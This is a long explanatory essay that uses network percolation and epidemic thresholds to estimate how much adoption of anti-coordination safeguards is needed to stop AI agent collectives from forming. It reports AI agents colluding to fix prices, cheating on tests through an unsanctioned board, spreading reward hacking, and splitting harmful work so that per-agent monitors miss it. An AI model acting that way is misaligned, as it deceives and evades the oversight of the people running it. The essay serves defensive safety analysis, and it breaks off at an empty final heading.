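# Whether partial adoption of anti-coordination safeguards can prevent an AI agent collective from forming

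## What counts as an agent collective, and what would a safeguard against one do?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with little human input. It plans a step, takes it using software tools, reads the result and repeats until the task is done. Firms and private users now run agents in large numbers, and many of these agents can affect one another through messages, shared files or public websites. An *agent collective* is a group of agents that work together toward an aim no human assigned to the group. An *anti-coordination safeguard* is any measure that stops agents from finding one another, recruiting one another or relaying messages for one another outside their assigned work. Some developers and users will adopt such safeguards and others will not, so it matters how much protection partial adoption gives.

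Suppose ten thousand agents work on the same part of the internet, writing code, answering customers and comparing prices. Seven thousand have a safeguard that makes them ignore strangers' invitations to take part in anything else. The other three thousand have none, because their developers saw no need for one or their users removed it. One of these three thousand gets stuck on its task and leaves a note asking other agents to help with a scheme of its own, and a second agent picks it up. The scheme might spread to all three thousand or stop at five. Much depends on whether the agents without safeguards can still reach one another when the other seven thousand refuse to pass anything on.

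### Reachability, coordination and collective agency

People use "collective" for at least three different conditions, and arguments about safeguards tend to slide between them.

The weakest condition is reachability, meaning that a message from one agent can get to another, directly or through intermediaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a direct message or a file that one agent writes and another reads. It treats each running copy of a model, with its own context, as a separate agent. Two copies of one model therefore have no link if they exchange nothing, and agents from rival firms have one once they use the same file store.

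Coordination on a task requires more. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an experiment with 45 agents. Each had its own machine, and all had access to a shared forum and the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With the strongest model tested, the group found 266 flaws, while agents searching separately with about a quarter of the computing budget found 21. Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the code that the separate agents were told to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents in the group did coordinate, but humans had set their aim, so they were not an agent collective in the sense used here.

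The strongest condition is collective agency, where a group behaves as one actor with aims that nobody gave it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with termites in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The goal of building a mound predicts a colony's behaviour rather well, though it would be odd to ascribe that goal to a single termite. They apply the same test to software, ascribing a goal to a group whenever doing so helps predict what the group does. In their example, each moderation bot on a social network only filters posts or raises engagement, but together the bots steadily shift users' political views. They also suggest that a group might come to protect itself, because agents that rely on one another for their tasks have a reason, as a group, to keep the group running, even if no single agent has that aim.

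In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of collective agency among advanced agents and called the subject speculative. Reid and colleagues have since listed "emergent collective agency" among the failures to expect in open environments, where no authority governs all the agents. They define it as new capabilities or goals that a population has but no single member does. They trace it to agents that persist and accumulate resources, infrastructure that changes in response to what agents do, and informal habits that become fixed once enough agents follow them. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test.

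Some cases fall in between. Anthropic also put three to eight agents into a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. No human had assigned the group the aim of keeping prices high, so the cartel fits the definition of an agent collective, but only modestly, because the joint aim served a goal that each agent already had.

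Riedl's *Emergent Coordination In Multi-agent Language Models* (2026) offers one way to measure whether agents are a crowd or an integrated group. The method measures how much the agents' present behaviour reveals about their later behaviour, then separates out the information that appears only when the agents are observed together rather than singly. Reid and colleagues report Riedl's finding that agents took on stable, differentiated roles that no one had assigned when their prompts told them to think about what the others might do. This is good evidence for unassigned organisation but weaker evidence for unassigned aims.

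Network theory directly covers only reachability, which is how many agents a message could get to, and so how large a group that depends on messages could become. It doesn't directly cover whether the agents would do anything together. Cutting every link also wouldn't rule out parallel behaviour, because copies of one model often make the same choice unprompted. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. If a feature of a shared environment set off bad behaviour in many copies at once, no agent would need to recruit another.

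### The sharp left turn, in one system and in many

*Institutional AI* (2026) states the underlying concern: "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". One reason is that agents can combine their abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others on writing vulnerable code, a task at which single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. A capable but cautious model paired with a weaker, less restricted one succeeded 43% of the time. In that case a human adversary would have to divide up the work. Agents in a collective would divide it up themselves, and each agent's part could look harmless to a monitor that reads one agent's record at a time.

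How fast such a danger might arrive is disputed, and some of the debate uses the phrase "sharp left turn", which comes from an older argument about single AI systems. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) used it for his prediction that a system's abilities would at some point begin to work far outside the situations it was trained for, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while its alignment, its tendency to pursue the aims its developers intended, would fail to carry over. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to leave descendants, through hunger and sexual desire, but when their descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

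Soares argues that very different kinds of training all teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so they improve ability in similar ways. He sees no comparable process that moves a system's goals towards the ones its developers want. Worse, a capable system has reasons to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, and those reasons work against any obedience that training instilled. He does not assume that the system rewrites itself.

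Critics have replied that natural selection was a crude design process, and that somewhat weaker AI systems controlled by others would restrain any one system. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capability. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision AI systems would have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

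Soares's argument doesn't require a second agent, but the version in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) does. The Google DeepMind paper argues that general intelligence may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent searches for filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis, and an orchestrating agent assembles a report that none of them could have written alone. The group's skills might accumulate gradually, or a better orchestrator might combine them all at once. Drawing on philosophical work on corporations, the paper adds that such a group may have motivational states distinct from those of its members.

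A patchwork might become very capable while doing only what humans asked of it, and a collective might form around an unassigned aim without any jump in ability. Will Anderson (2026) warns of the second possibility in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, where he describes "sudden turns" by large groups of agents that share a context and go wrong together. A patchwork depends on the links between its agents, so cutting links could hinder it, but would do nothing about a single system that makes the leap alone, as in Soares's scenario. Tomašev and colleagues expect that if connecting agents stays costly, the network will stay sparse and general intelligence will emerge later.

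### Where a safeguard can act

Some safeguards are built into the agent. A coding agent with such a safeguard might find a note in a shared folder in which another agent asks for help with a job outside the coding agent's task. It would decline and would not copy the note anywhere else. Not copying the note matters as much as declining, because an agent that declines but still forwards the note lets the request reach other agents that might accept.

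Other safeguards act on the connection between agents. A firm can block two agents from opening a channel to each other, or require each to prove its identity before they exchange any messages. Tomašev and colleagues propose, for instance, that an agent that runs code should send requests to agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway.

A third place to apply safeguards is the platform, or more generally any *shared medium*, meaning anything that many agents can read and write to. The operator of a message board might tie every account to a verified owner and freeze posting when traffic between agents suddenly jumps. These rules apply to every agent that uses the board, including those whose developers adopted no safeguards.

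Reporting works differently because it leaves the links between agents in place. An agent that receives a recruiting message alerts a human overseer, who can then shut down the agents that sent it or warn other firms. One report could in principle be enough to break up a group even if none of the other members has a safeguard.

Different people also have to carry out these measures. A developer can train a model to decline, but only whoever runs a message board can police it. Reid and colleagues point out that identity controls cover only the agents whose operators chose compatible standards, and that self-hosted agents have no natural issuer of credentials.

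### Ten agents and a message board

Some terms from network theory make the question more precise. Suppose there are ten agents, numbered 1 to 10. Agent 1 can exchange messages with agents 2 through 6. Agents 6 through 10 form a chain, in which each agent can exchange messages with the next.

An agent's *degree* is the number of other agents it can exchange messages with. Agent 1 has degree 5, agents 6 to 9 have degree 2, and the rest have degree 1. A *hub* is an agent, platform or service with far more connections than most. The only hub here is agent 1. A *connected group* is a set of agents in which a chain of connections links every pair of members. At the start, all ten agents form one connected group.

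Now suppose safeguarded agents refuse both to join and to relay. If agents 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 carry the safeguard, adoption is 50%, but the other five (1, 6, 7, 8 and 9) still form a single connected group. If only agents 1 and 8 carry it, adoption is 20%, but the largest *fragment* (a connected group of unsafeguarded agents) has two members.

Adding a message board that all ten agents can read and write lets every agent reach every other in one step. The board is in effect a hub with ten connections. Safeguards inside agents 1 and 8 don't act on the board, so the other eight agents stay connected.

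### What "half have adopted" can mean

The example counted agents. Public commitments usually count something else, and the figures can differ a great deal. Here are four imaginary firms, two of which have adopted a safeguard for everything they run:

| Firm | Safeguard | Models | Running agents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 2 | 8,000 | 50% |
| B | Yes | 3 | 1,000 | 30% |
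| C | Yes | 3 | 500 | 10% |
| D | No | 2 | 500 | 10% |
| **Adopted** | | **6 of 10 (60%)** | **1,500 of 10,000 (15%)** | **40%** |

Half of the firms have adopted, and 85% of the agents remain unsafeguarded.

Real populations can be at least as lopsided. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the evaluation group METR as reporting that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments, all of them run by a single firm. Reid and colleagues cite more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for which security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners, or nearly 90 agents per owner. They read this as a sign of fabricated identities. If they are right, the number of agents is also in doubt.

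Counting the models that have a safeguard can give a misleading picture of how many agents have one. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents, so one developer's decision could greatly change the share of agents covered. But an agent also includes the software around the model, and a safeguard in that software is not carried over when someone else builds on the model. Computing power is a better measure of how many more agents operators could start than of how many are running now.

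The *adoption share*, written *a*, is the fraction of running agents that carry the safeguard. Running agents are the relevant unit for network calculations because they pass messages along. In the table, *a* is 0.15.

### Near-universal adoption or fragmentation

One position is that adoption must be near-universal because any gap is enough for a collective to form. Unsafeguarded agents can meet on a shared medium even if most agents there are safeguarded, and their number can grow because operators can easily copy software. Harm also doesn't always require many agents, since the experiment by Jones and others needed only two models. On this view, moving from 70% to 90% adoption reduces the number of agents that could join a collective but doesn't remove the danger.

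On the other view, safeguards need only fragment the network. A large collective needs routes between its members, and above a certain share of adoption, called the percolation threshold, no large connected group of unsafeguarded agents remains. For example, three thousand unsafeguarded agents split into five hundred unconnected groups of six could not act as one collective. If this is right, a minority of developers could refuse the safeguard without making a large collective possible, provided that no message board or file store reconnects the groups and that a group of six can do little harm.

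## What share of agents must be safeguarded to break up a network?

The percolation threshold depends on how many contacts agents have and how unevenly those contacts are distributed. It can be found with a few lines of algebra if connections and safeguards are assigned at random, and if safeguarded agents neither join a collective nor relay messages for one. Under these assumptions, a collective could grow only through the network that remains after removing the safeguarded agents and their connections.

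### Deriving the threshold

The calculation estimates how many further agents, on average, could receive a message once it reaches an agent along one connection. This number is usually higher than the average degree minus one, because connections lead more often to agents that have many of them.

Suppose half of the agents have 2 contacts each and half have 8, so the average is 5. The agents with 8 contacts have 80% of the connection ends, so a message sent along a random connection reaches one of them 80% of the time. It can then go on to 7 agents besides the sender. The other 20% of the time, it reaches an agent with 2 contacts and can go on to only 1. On average, the message can go on to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 further agents.

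The same reasoning works for any mix of degrees. Write P(k) for the fraction of agents with degree k, ⟨k⟩ for the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of the squared degree. A random connection leads to an agent of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, and that agent has k − 1 other contacts. Multiplying these two quantities and adding up over all degrees gives the *branching factor*, the average number of further agents reachable from an agent that a message has just reached:

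κ = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

At an adoption share of *a*, each further contact is unsafeguarded with probability 1 − a, so each unsafeguarded agent leads on average to κ(1 − a) more. If that number is 0.75, the message reaches 0.75 new agents at the next step, then about 0.56, then 0.42, and it soon dies out. If the number is 1.5, the steps run 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and upwards until the message starts to run out of new agents. The change comes at one. A *giant component*, meaning a connected group that contains a fixed fraction of all agents however large the network grows, exists among the unsafeguarded agents when

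κ(1 − a) > 1

and it disappears once *a* exceeds 1 − 1/κ.

Molloy and Reed published the criterion in 1995 for intact networks. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived it another way and extended it to random removal. They calculated how removing a random fraction of the nodes reduces the connections of the rest, then asked when a node in a large group still has two connections on average, one leading in and one leading out. (Their κ is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, one more than the κ used here, so their formula looks different but gives the same threshold.) In the same year Callaway, Newman and colleagues, in *Network robustness and fragility*, derived the threshold using generating functions, which also give the sizes of the groups on either side of it. Both papers dealt mainly with breakdowns in networks such as the internet, where engineers want the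 large connected group to survive. With AI agents the aim is to break that group up, but the same algebra applies.

### From 50% to 90% adoption

In the best-known random network, every pair of agents is equally likely to be connected. Degrees then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean degree of 5, ⟨k²⟩ is 30, κ is (30 − 5)/5 = 5, and the threshold is 80%. If every agent has exactly 4 contacts, κ is 3 and the threshold is 67%.

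The threshold depends on how degrees vary between agents as well as on their average. When agents average 5 contacts, the threshold is 75% if every agent has exactly 5, 80% if degrees are Poisson and 83% for the mix of 2s and 8s above. A few hubs can raise it much higher.

The size of the largest group also matters, and for the Poisson network it is easy to find. Removing agents at random leaves another Poisson network, with a smaller mean degree of c = 5(1 − a). Let S be the share of the unsafeguarded agents that belong to the giant component. An agent is outside it only if all of that agent's contacts are outside it too, which happens with probability e^(−cS), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. So S must satisfy S = 1 − e^(−cS). At 50% adoption c is 2.5 and S comes out at 0.89. Here are the results for 10,000 agents:

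| Adoption share | Unsafeguarded agents | How they are connected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 99% in one group of about 9,930 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 89% in one group of about 4,460 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 58% in one group of about 1,750 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 37% in one group of about 930 |
| 85% | 1,500 | Fragments only, average size 4 |
| 90% | 1,000 | Fragments only, average size 2 |

The 70% row applies to the three thousand unsafeguarded agents in the earlier example if they have about five contacts each. A scheme that one of them starts could reach 1,750 agents or only a handful, depending on where in the network it begins.

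Adoption below the threshold still helps. Between 50% and 75% adoption, the number of unsafeguarded agents halves, while the largest group shrinks by almost four-fifths. A network of ordinary size also breaks up gradually around 80%. The average fragment has about 20 agents at 81% adoption, 10 at 82% and 4 at 85%, so anyone aiming for small fragments would want adoption several percentage points above the threshold.

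These averages describe the fragment around a randomly chosen unsafeguarded agent, which gives large fragments more weight. When 85% of agents are safeguarded, about three-quarters of the fragments are single agents. The largest fragment among 1,500 unsafeguarded agents would typically have two or three dozen members. That is far smaller than a collective of thousands, but more than enough for a harm that requires only two cooperating models.

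### Safeguards that need both ends

So far, one safeguarded agent has been enough to block a connection. But some safeguards work only if both agents have them. In mutual authentication, for example, two agents show each other credentials that limit them to their assigned work. An owner may want an agent to deal with agents that have no credentials. If the agent accepts those connections unchecked, only connections between two safeguarded agents are protected.

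A message can then pass between unsafeguarded agents in two ways. It can go directly, which gives κ(1 − a) new unsafeguarded agents per step as before. It can also go through one safeguarded intermediary. An unsafeguarded agent has κa safeguarded contacts on average, and each of these leads to κ(1 − a) unsafeguarded ones, which adds κ²a(1 − a). Longer detours don't exist, because two safeguarded agents in a row block the message. Spread therefore dies out only when

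κ(1 − a) + κ²a(1 − a) < 1

With κ = 5 and 80% adoption, the direct term is 1 and the detours add 4. The sum falls to 1 only when adoption reaches about 96.6%. Out of 10,000 agents, 2,000 could lack the safeguard if it works when either agent on a link has it, but only about 340 could lack it if both agents need it.

| Branching factor κ | Adoption needed if either end can cut the connection | Adoption needed if both ends must carry the safeguard |
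|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 81% |
| 3 | 67% | 91% |
| 5 | 80% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |

Contact-tracing apps for COVID-19 had this structure, since an app can warn its user about an infected person only if that person has the app too. The model in *A message-passing approach to epidemic tracing and mitigation with apps* (2020) assumes that app users can infect others only if they caught the disease from someone without the app. Rizi, Faqeeh and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing*, deleted the links between pairs of app users and derived the threshold that gives 96.6% here. *How to Return to Normalcy* (2020) separately calculated that mobile devices that record who has been near whom would need adoption above 95%.

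Such a design also leaves adopters exposed. In one case that Rizi and colleagues simulated, 80% of people used the app and a single infection had about an even chance of starting an epidemic. Epidemics that did start reached about 80% of the population, because app users could still catch the disease from others. Safeguarded agents that accept unchecked connections could likewise be recruited by any unsafeguarded contact.

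The same mathematics applies to other safeguard designs. *Heterogeneous Bond Percolation on Multitype Networks with an Application to Epidemic Dynamics* (Allard, Noël and colleagues, 2008) derives a general threshold for networks with several types of node, where the chance that a connection works depends on the types at its two ends and on its direction. An agent that accepts invitations but never passes them on blocks onward spread just as effectively as one that declines, so the threshold remains 80%, although some safeguarded agents end up on the edge of the group. If all safeguarded agents declined but still forwarded messages, the unsafeguarded ones could reach one another at any adoption share short of 100%.

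The difference between 96.6% and 80% can therefore depend on a default setting. If agents with credentials refuse everything from agents without them, except perhaps plain requests for their assigned work, mutual authentication works even when only one of the two agents has adopted it. Adopters then lose some business with non-adopters, which gives firms a reason to choose the weaker default.

### When safeguards and recruitment sometimes fail

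A contact may lead an unsafeguarded agent to join and start recruiting only some of the time. Multiplying κ by the chance that this happens gives the *reproduction number*, R0, the average number of further agents that one joined agent brings in when none is safeguarded. If κ is 5 and half of all contacts succeed, R0 is 2.5 and the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. With the same κ, if fewer than one contact in five succeeds, R0 is below one and a large collective can't grow this way even without safeguards. Callaway and colleagues model the equivalent case by removing connections at random as well as nodes.

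Safeguards fail too. Let *e* now stand for a safeguard's efficacy, the fraction of joinings that it prevents in an agent that carries it. Safeguards then prevent a fraction ae of all the joinings that would otherwise happen, and spread dies out when

R0(1 − ae) < 1

The adoption share must therefore exceed (1 − 1/R0)/e. Epidemiologists use the same formula for vaccines. *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*, for example, divides the threshold for a perfect vaccine by the real vaccine's efficacy to get the coverage needed.

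If R0 is 5 and a safeguard prevents 90% of joinings, 89% of agents (0.8/0.9) must adopt it to stop the spread. At 80% efficacy, every agent must adopt it. At 70%, even universal adoption fails, because each joined agent still brings in 1.5 others. A safeguard whose efficacy is below 1 − 1/R0 can't stop the spread even if every agent has it. *Evaluating human papillomavirus vaccination programs in Canada* gives a worked example of this limit, in which no amount of vaccination eradicates the targeted types of virus if the vaccine's efficacy is below 77%.

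If R0 is 5 and the best available safeguard prevents 75% of joinings, even universal adoption would not break up the network. The effort spent persuading the last reluctant developers would do more good if it went into improving the safeguard or reducing the number of connections. Adoption and efficacy enter the formula only as a product, so raising either by a given percentage has the same effect.

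When a safeguard works only if both connected agents have adopted it, the share of connections with working protection is roughly a²e, so adoption matters more than effectiveness. Rizi and colleagues similarly found that the share of people using an app mattered more than how reliably the app led to quarantine. With κ = 5, a safeguard of this kind that works nine times in ten needs about 98% adoption to break up the network.

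A second layer of safeguards can make up for much of what the first one misses. Suppose the first layer stops 90% of attempts to join, and an agent that joins anyway has a 90% chance of never recruiting another. If the two layers fail independently, their combined efficacy is 99%, and the adoption needed falls from 89% to 81%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an argument that persuades a model to join may also persuade it to recruit.

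It also matters whether *e* is the share of invitations a safeguard blocks or the share of agents it keeps from ever joining. If a safeguard blocks 90% of invitations, an agent that receives ten, each with an independent 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of joining. Test results that report one refusal rate per attempt will therefore overstate a safeguard's efficacy wherever recruiters can try again.

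Shared media, such as forums, raise the required share of safeguarded agents the most. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in AI trading systems, gives a simple reproduction number (R0) for AI agents: the number of agents that read each message, multiplied by the chance that a reader both follows it and passes it on. On a forum where every agent reads every post, each post reaches all the other agents. By the study's calculation, even the most resistant model it considers then passes the threshold for self-sustaining spread once there are more than ten agents. By the same formula, a board with 10,000 readers, each with a 1% chance of joining and reposting, has an R0 of about 100, so spread stops only if 99% of the agents carry a perfect safeguard. *Fun with maths*, a paper on malaria eradication, gives the same 99% for a disease with an R0 of 100, which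 malaria can exceed in places that suit it.

So the 80% figure applies to agents that mostly exchange messages with a few contacts. If the network includes an open board, nearly all agents would need nearly perfect internal safeguards, unless the board itself has rules.

### Percolation applied to colluding agents

*Critical Mass* (Jenkins, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies this mathematics directly to AI agents that collude. It derives thresholds for the number of agents, the density of their network and the bandwidth of their communication. Coordinated malicious activity sustains itself beyond these thresholds in the paper's model. Jenkins describes the change as sharp and analogous to percolation on random graphs.

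The paper also defines an R0 for corrupted behaviour that spreads between agents that trust one another, and derives conditions under which one compromised agent brings down a whole system. It proposes interventions modelled on vaccination. It also discusses detecting covert coordination from the information that agents' behaviour carries jointly, an approach related to Riedl's.

The thresholds and the conditions on R0 are mathematical results that hold for any system that fits the model. The evidence that agents fit it comes from simulations, which Jenkins ran with various networks, agent designs and attack scenarios. Simulations can show that the equations still hold under some complications that the algebra leaves out. They are weak evidence about deployed agents, because if the simulated agents collude according to the rule that the equations assume, agreement between the simulations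 and the equations mostly checks the algebra. Jenkins says that the results yield guidelines for deployment, but simulations can't support such guidelines until someone has measured the joining rates and connections of real agents.

The paper is reasonable grounds for the general expectation that collusion can appear suddenly as a network gets denser, but not for preferring one adoption target, such as 80%, to another.

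### Assumptions that evidence can test

The 80% figure depends on several assumptions about how agents connect and behave. Any of them could be false, and the true share could be higher or lower than 80% depending on which ones are.

The 80% threshold at κ = 5 assumes that safeguards fall on agents at random. This is doubtful, because developers decide for whole fleets at once and agents from one fleet often work together. If a safeguard works from either end, the threshold depends on the fraction of an unsafeguarded agent's contacts that are also unsafeguarded. That fraction is 1 − a under random placement, and it has to stay below 20% at κ = 5. Suppose 90% of agents carry the safeguard, but the other 10% belong to one firm and have half of their contacts among themselves. Each one reached then leads to 2.5 more, so the firm's agents can form a large group despite 90% adoption overall. If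 unsafeguarded agents deal mostly with safeguarded ones, less than 80% adoption could be enough.

The effect is less simple for safeguards that work only when both agents in a link have them. Rizi and colleagues found that strong clustering of app users could do harm, because it left the other people connected to one another, and that strong avoidance between app users could do even more harm. With message logs that record which agents have a safeguard, researchers could determine how far real placement departs from random, including whether the hubs have one.

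*Chance alone decides who is connected.* The derivation ignores loops, such as three agents all connected to one another. Cohen and colleagues show that loops are negligible in a large random network at or below the point where a giant component forms. But working teams of agents have many loops, so some connections only lead back to agents that already have the message. Other things being equal, this should slow the spread.

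In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave 12 networks of 256 agents a programming problem with a faulty test. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Some networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and the others had random links. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but the experiment had little power to detect it.

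*One contact is enough to recruit.* In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid also planted 64 honest agents in each network, which corresponds to 25% adoption of a perfect safeguard. Each agent had six random contacts, so κ is 5 and the formula predicts that cheating will spread past the honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating did spread, from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

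If 44% were the chance of success per contact, R0 would be about 2.2, and only about 55% of agents would need safeguards. That is a rough guess, since some agents had several cheating neighbours, and copying a shortcut is easier than joining a scheme. R0 also varies with the task, and on a second problem no agent cheated. If agents join only after hearing from several others, a branching calculation based on single contacts does not apply.

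*The network stays fixed.* A fragment stays isolated only while its members keep the same contacts. In the Poisson network at 85% adoption, each unsafeguarded agent that a message reaches leads to 0.75 more on average. If each of these agents replaces all its contacts while still recruiting, that number roughly doubles to 1.5, and a large collective can form over time in a network that looks fragmented at any one moment. Agents that open new channels would have a similar effect.

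Changing contacts can also hinder agreement. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents trying to settle on one of two words, with behaviour copied from four language models. For two pairs of words, the agents never reached consensus when every agent could meet every other. For one of those pairs, they did reach consensus on sparse networks where each agent kept meeting the same few neighbours. The effect depended on these repeated meetings, which constant reshuffling of the links removes. Fixed, sparse connections may therefore limit how far a scheme can spread while making it easier for the agents within reach to agree on one.

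## Does it matter which agents and platforms adopt?

The 80% threshold applies when agents have about five contacts each and adopt safeguards at random. If the network has hubs, a larger share of agents must adopt at random, because one hub without a safeguard can keep a great many other agents connected. If the hubs themselves adopt, far fewer agents need a safeguard.

### Hubs and random adoption

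Two example networks both average about 8.7 contacts per agent. In the first, every pair of agents is equally likely to be connected, so κ equals this average and the threshold is 1 − 1/8.7, or 88%.

In the second network, each agent has between 4 and 100 contacts, and the number of agents with k contacts is proportional to k^(−2.5). Under this power law, there are almost six times as many agents with 20 contacts as with 40. About half of the agents have only 4 or 5 contacts. Just over 1% have 50 or more, but they contribute more than a third of ⟨k²⟩. This makes κ about 18 and the threshold 94%, so only 6% of agents can go without a safeguard, compared with 12% in the first network.

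The threshold rises with the number of contacts the best-connected agents can have. If they can have 1,000, random adoption must reach 98%, and if they can have 10,000, it must reach 99.5%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002) worked out the limiting case for epidemics in *Immunization of complex networks*. When the number of contacts follows a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, the mean squared number of contacts, ⟨k²⟩, grows without bound as the network grows, and random immunisation is certain to stop the infection only if it reaches everyone. When they simulated an infection on a map of the internet with 6,313 nodes, immunising a random quarter of the nodes reduced the level of infection by less than half.

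### Adoption by the best-connected agents

If the best-connected agents in the second network adopt first instead, the large group of unsafeguarded agents disappears at 46% adoption. At that point, every agent with seven or more contacts has adopted, along with some of those with six.

Adopting in the opposite order is much worse than adopting at random. If every agent adopts except those with 50 or more contacts, adoption is almost 99%, yet each of these hubs still has six or seven other hubs among its contacts. In a network of 10,000 agents, about 125 hubs would remain, nearly all of them in one connected group.

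Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, showed the same contrast in simulations. They grew a network of 10,000 nodes in which new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. When they removed nodes at random, single nodes broke off one at a time and the main group survived very high losses. When they removed the best-connected nodes first, the network broke up after 18% were gone. The figure was about 3% for a map of the internet and 6.7% for a sample of 325,729 web pages. These shares are well below 46% because many nodes in such networks have only one or two links, whereas every agent in the example has at least four. Targeting hubs would therefore be less effective at breaking up a group of agents that all have several channels open.

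Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani modelled an infection that nodes can recover from and catch again, much as an agent might leave a collective and later rejoin. In a network with hubs, immunising the best-connected 16% of nodes ended the epidemic. That figure is for one fairly low infection rate, and their formula gives a higher share when the infection spreads more easily. In a network where every node had nearly the same number of links, immunising the best-connected nodes worked no better than immunising nodes at random.

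### Choosing adopters with and without a map

Ranking agents by degree requires knowing how many connections each agent has. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, described a method that doesn't need this information. It picks nodes at random and immunises a random contact of each. Since connections lead more often to well-connected nodes, the method finds hubs. In power-law networks where random immunisation must cover nearly 100% of nodes, this method needed to cover about 25%, although networks with no poorly connected members need more. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) described another method that uses only local information and performs almost as well as full targeting.

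For AI agents, an auditor could sample message logs, pick one correspondent from each log and ask that correspondent's operator to adopt.

With a complete map of the network, there are better ways to choose which nodes to safeguard than ranking them by degree. Hubs often connect to the same other hubs, so safeguarding one of them may not cut anyone off. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, scored each node by its own connections and those of nodes a few steps away, removed the top scorer, recalculated and repeated. When this method had removed enough nodes to break up a network of Twitter users, removing the same number by simpler rankings still left 30% to 70% of the network in one group. Breaking up the network with the simpler rankings meant removing about 50% more nodes.

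In *Network dismantling*, Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016) improved on Morone and Makse's method. They broke up the same Twitter network of 532,000 users by removing 3.4% of them, whereas the earlier method required removing 5.6%.

The two papers disagree about which nodes belong in the set. Morone and Makse emphasise "weak nodes", which have few connections but sit among hubs. Braunstein and colleagues found that there are very many nearly optimal sets, and that any node with few connections can be replaced by others with little loss. If they are right, the refusal of one poorly connected agent hardly matters, because an organiser can recruit others instead.

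Choosing adopters carefully helps even in networks without large hubs. The table compares four ways of choosing them in the random network from the previous section, which has an average of 5 contacts. The second row uses the formula of Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, and the last row gives the result Braunstein and colleagues obtained on networks of ten million nodes.

| How adopters are chosen | What the organiser must know | Adoption needed |
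|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing | 80% |
| Contacts named by random agents | One contact of each agent asked | 67% |
| Best-connected first | Every agent's degree | 47% |
| Best set found | The whole network | 28% |

A network that counts as "broken up" can still contain sizeable groups. Braunstein and colleagues stopped removing nodes once every group in the Twitter network had fewer than 1,000 members, and several hundred agents could do a good deal together. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) reports that under optimal removal the giant component disappears abruptly, across networks with very different degree distributions. A campaign that recruits most of the right adopters, but not quite enough, could therefore leave a large group intact.

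All these shares assume that safeguards never fail, which is hardest to achieve at hubs because they receive the most invitations. If a safeguard blocks each invitation with 99% probability, a hub that receives 100 invitations still has a 63% chance of joining. Hubs therefore need better safeguards than other agents, and need them earlier.

### One board and a thousand agents

Suppose a thousand agents can all read and write to one message board. Any two agents without safeguards can find each other there, so safeguards inside the agents prevent this only if at least 999 agents adopt them. To safeguard the board itself, only its operator has to adopt.

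The operator's safeguard still has to work well. If each reader has a 1% chance of joining and reposting an invitation, R0 is about 10, so a filter must catch more than 90% of invitations to stop the spread.

The board can limit how many agents see each post without anyone having to recognise which posts are invitations. If it shows each post to 50 agents instead of all thousand, R0 falls to 0.5. Useful posts also reach fewer agents, which gives operators a reason to resist such limits.

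Adoption by one board operator is enough only if there is only one board. If the same agents can use twenty boards and nineteen operators adopt safeguards, the agents can still all connect through the twentieth. Nearly all boards must then adopt, instead of nearly all agents. Twenty operators are easier to persuade than a thousand agent owners, but an unsanctioned board, like the one in the July 2026 case that Greenblatt reports, may have no operator to persuade.

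### The structure of Moltbook

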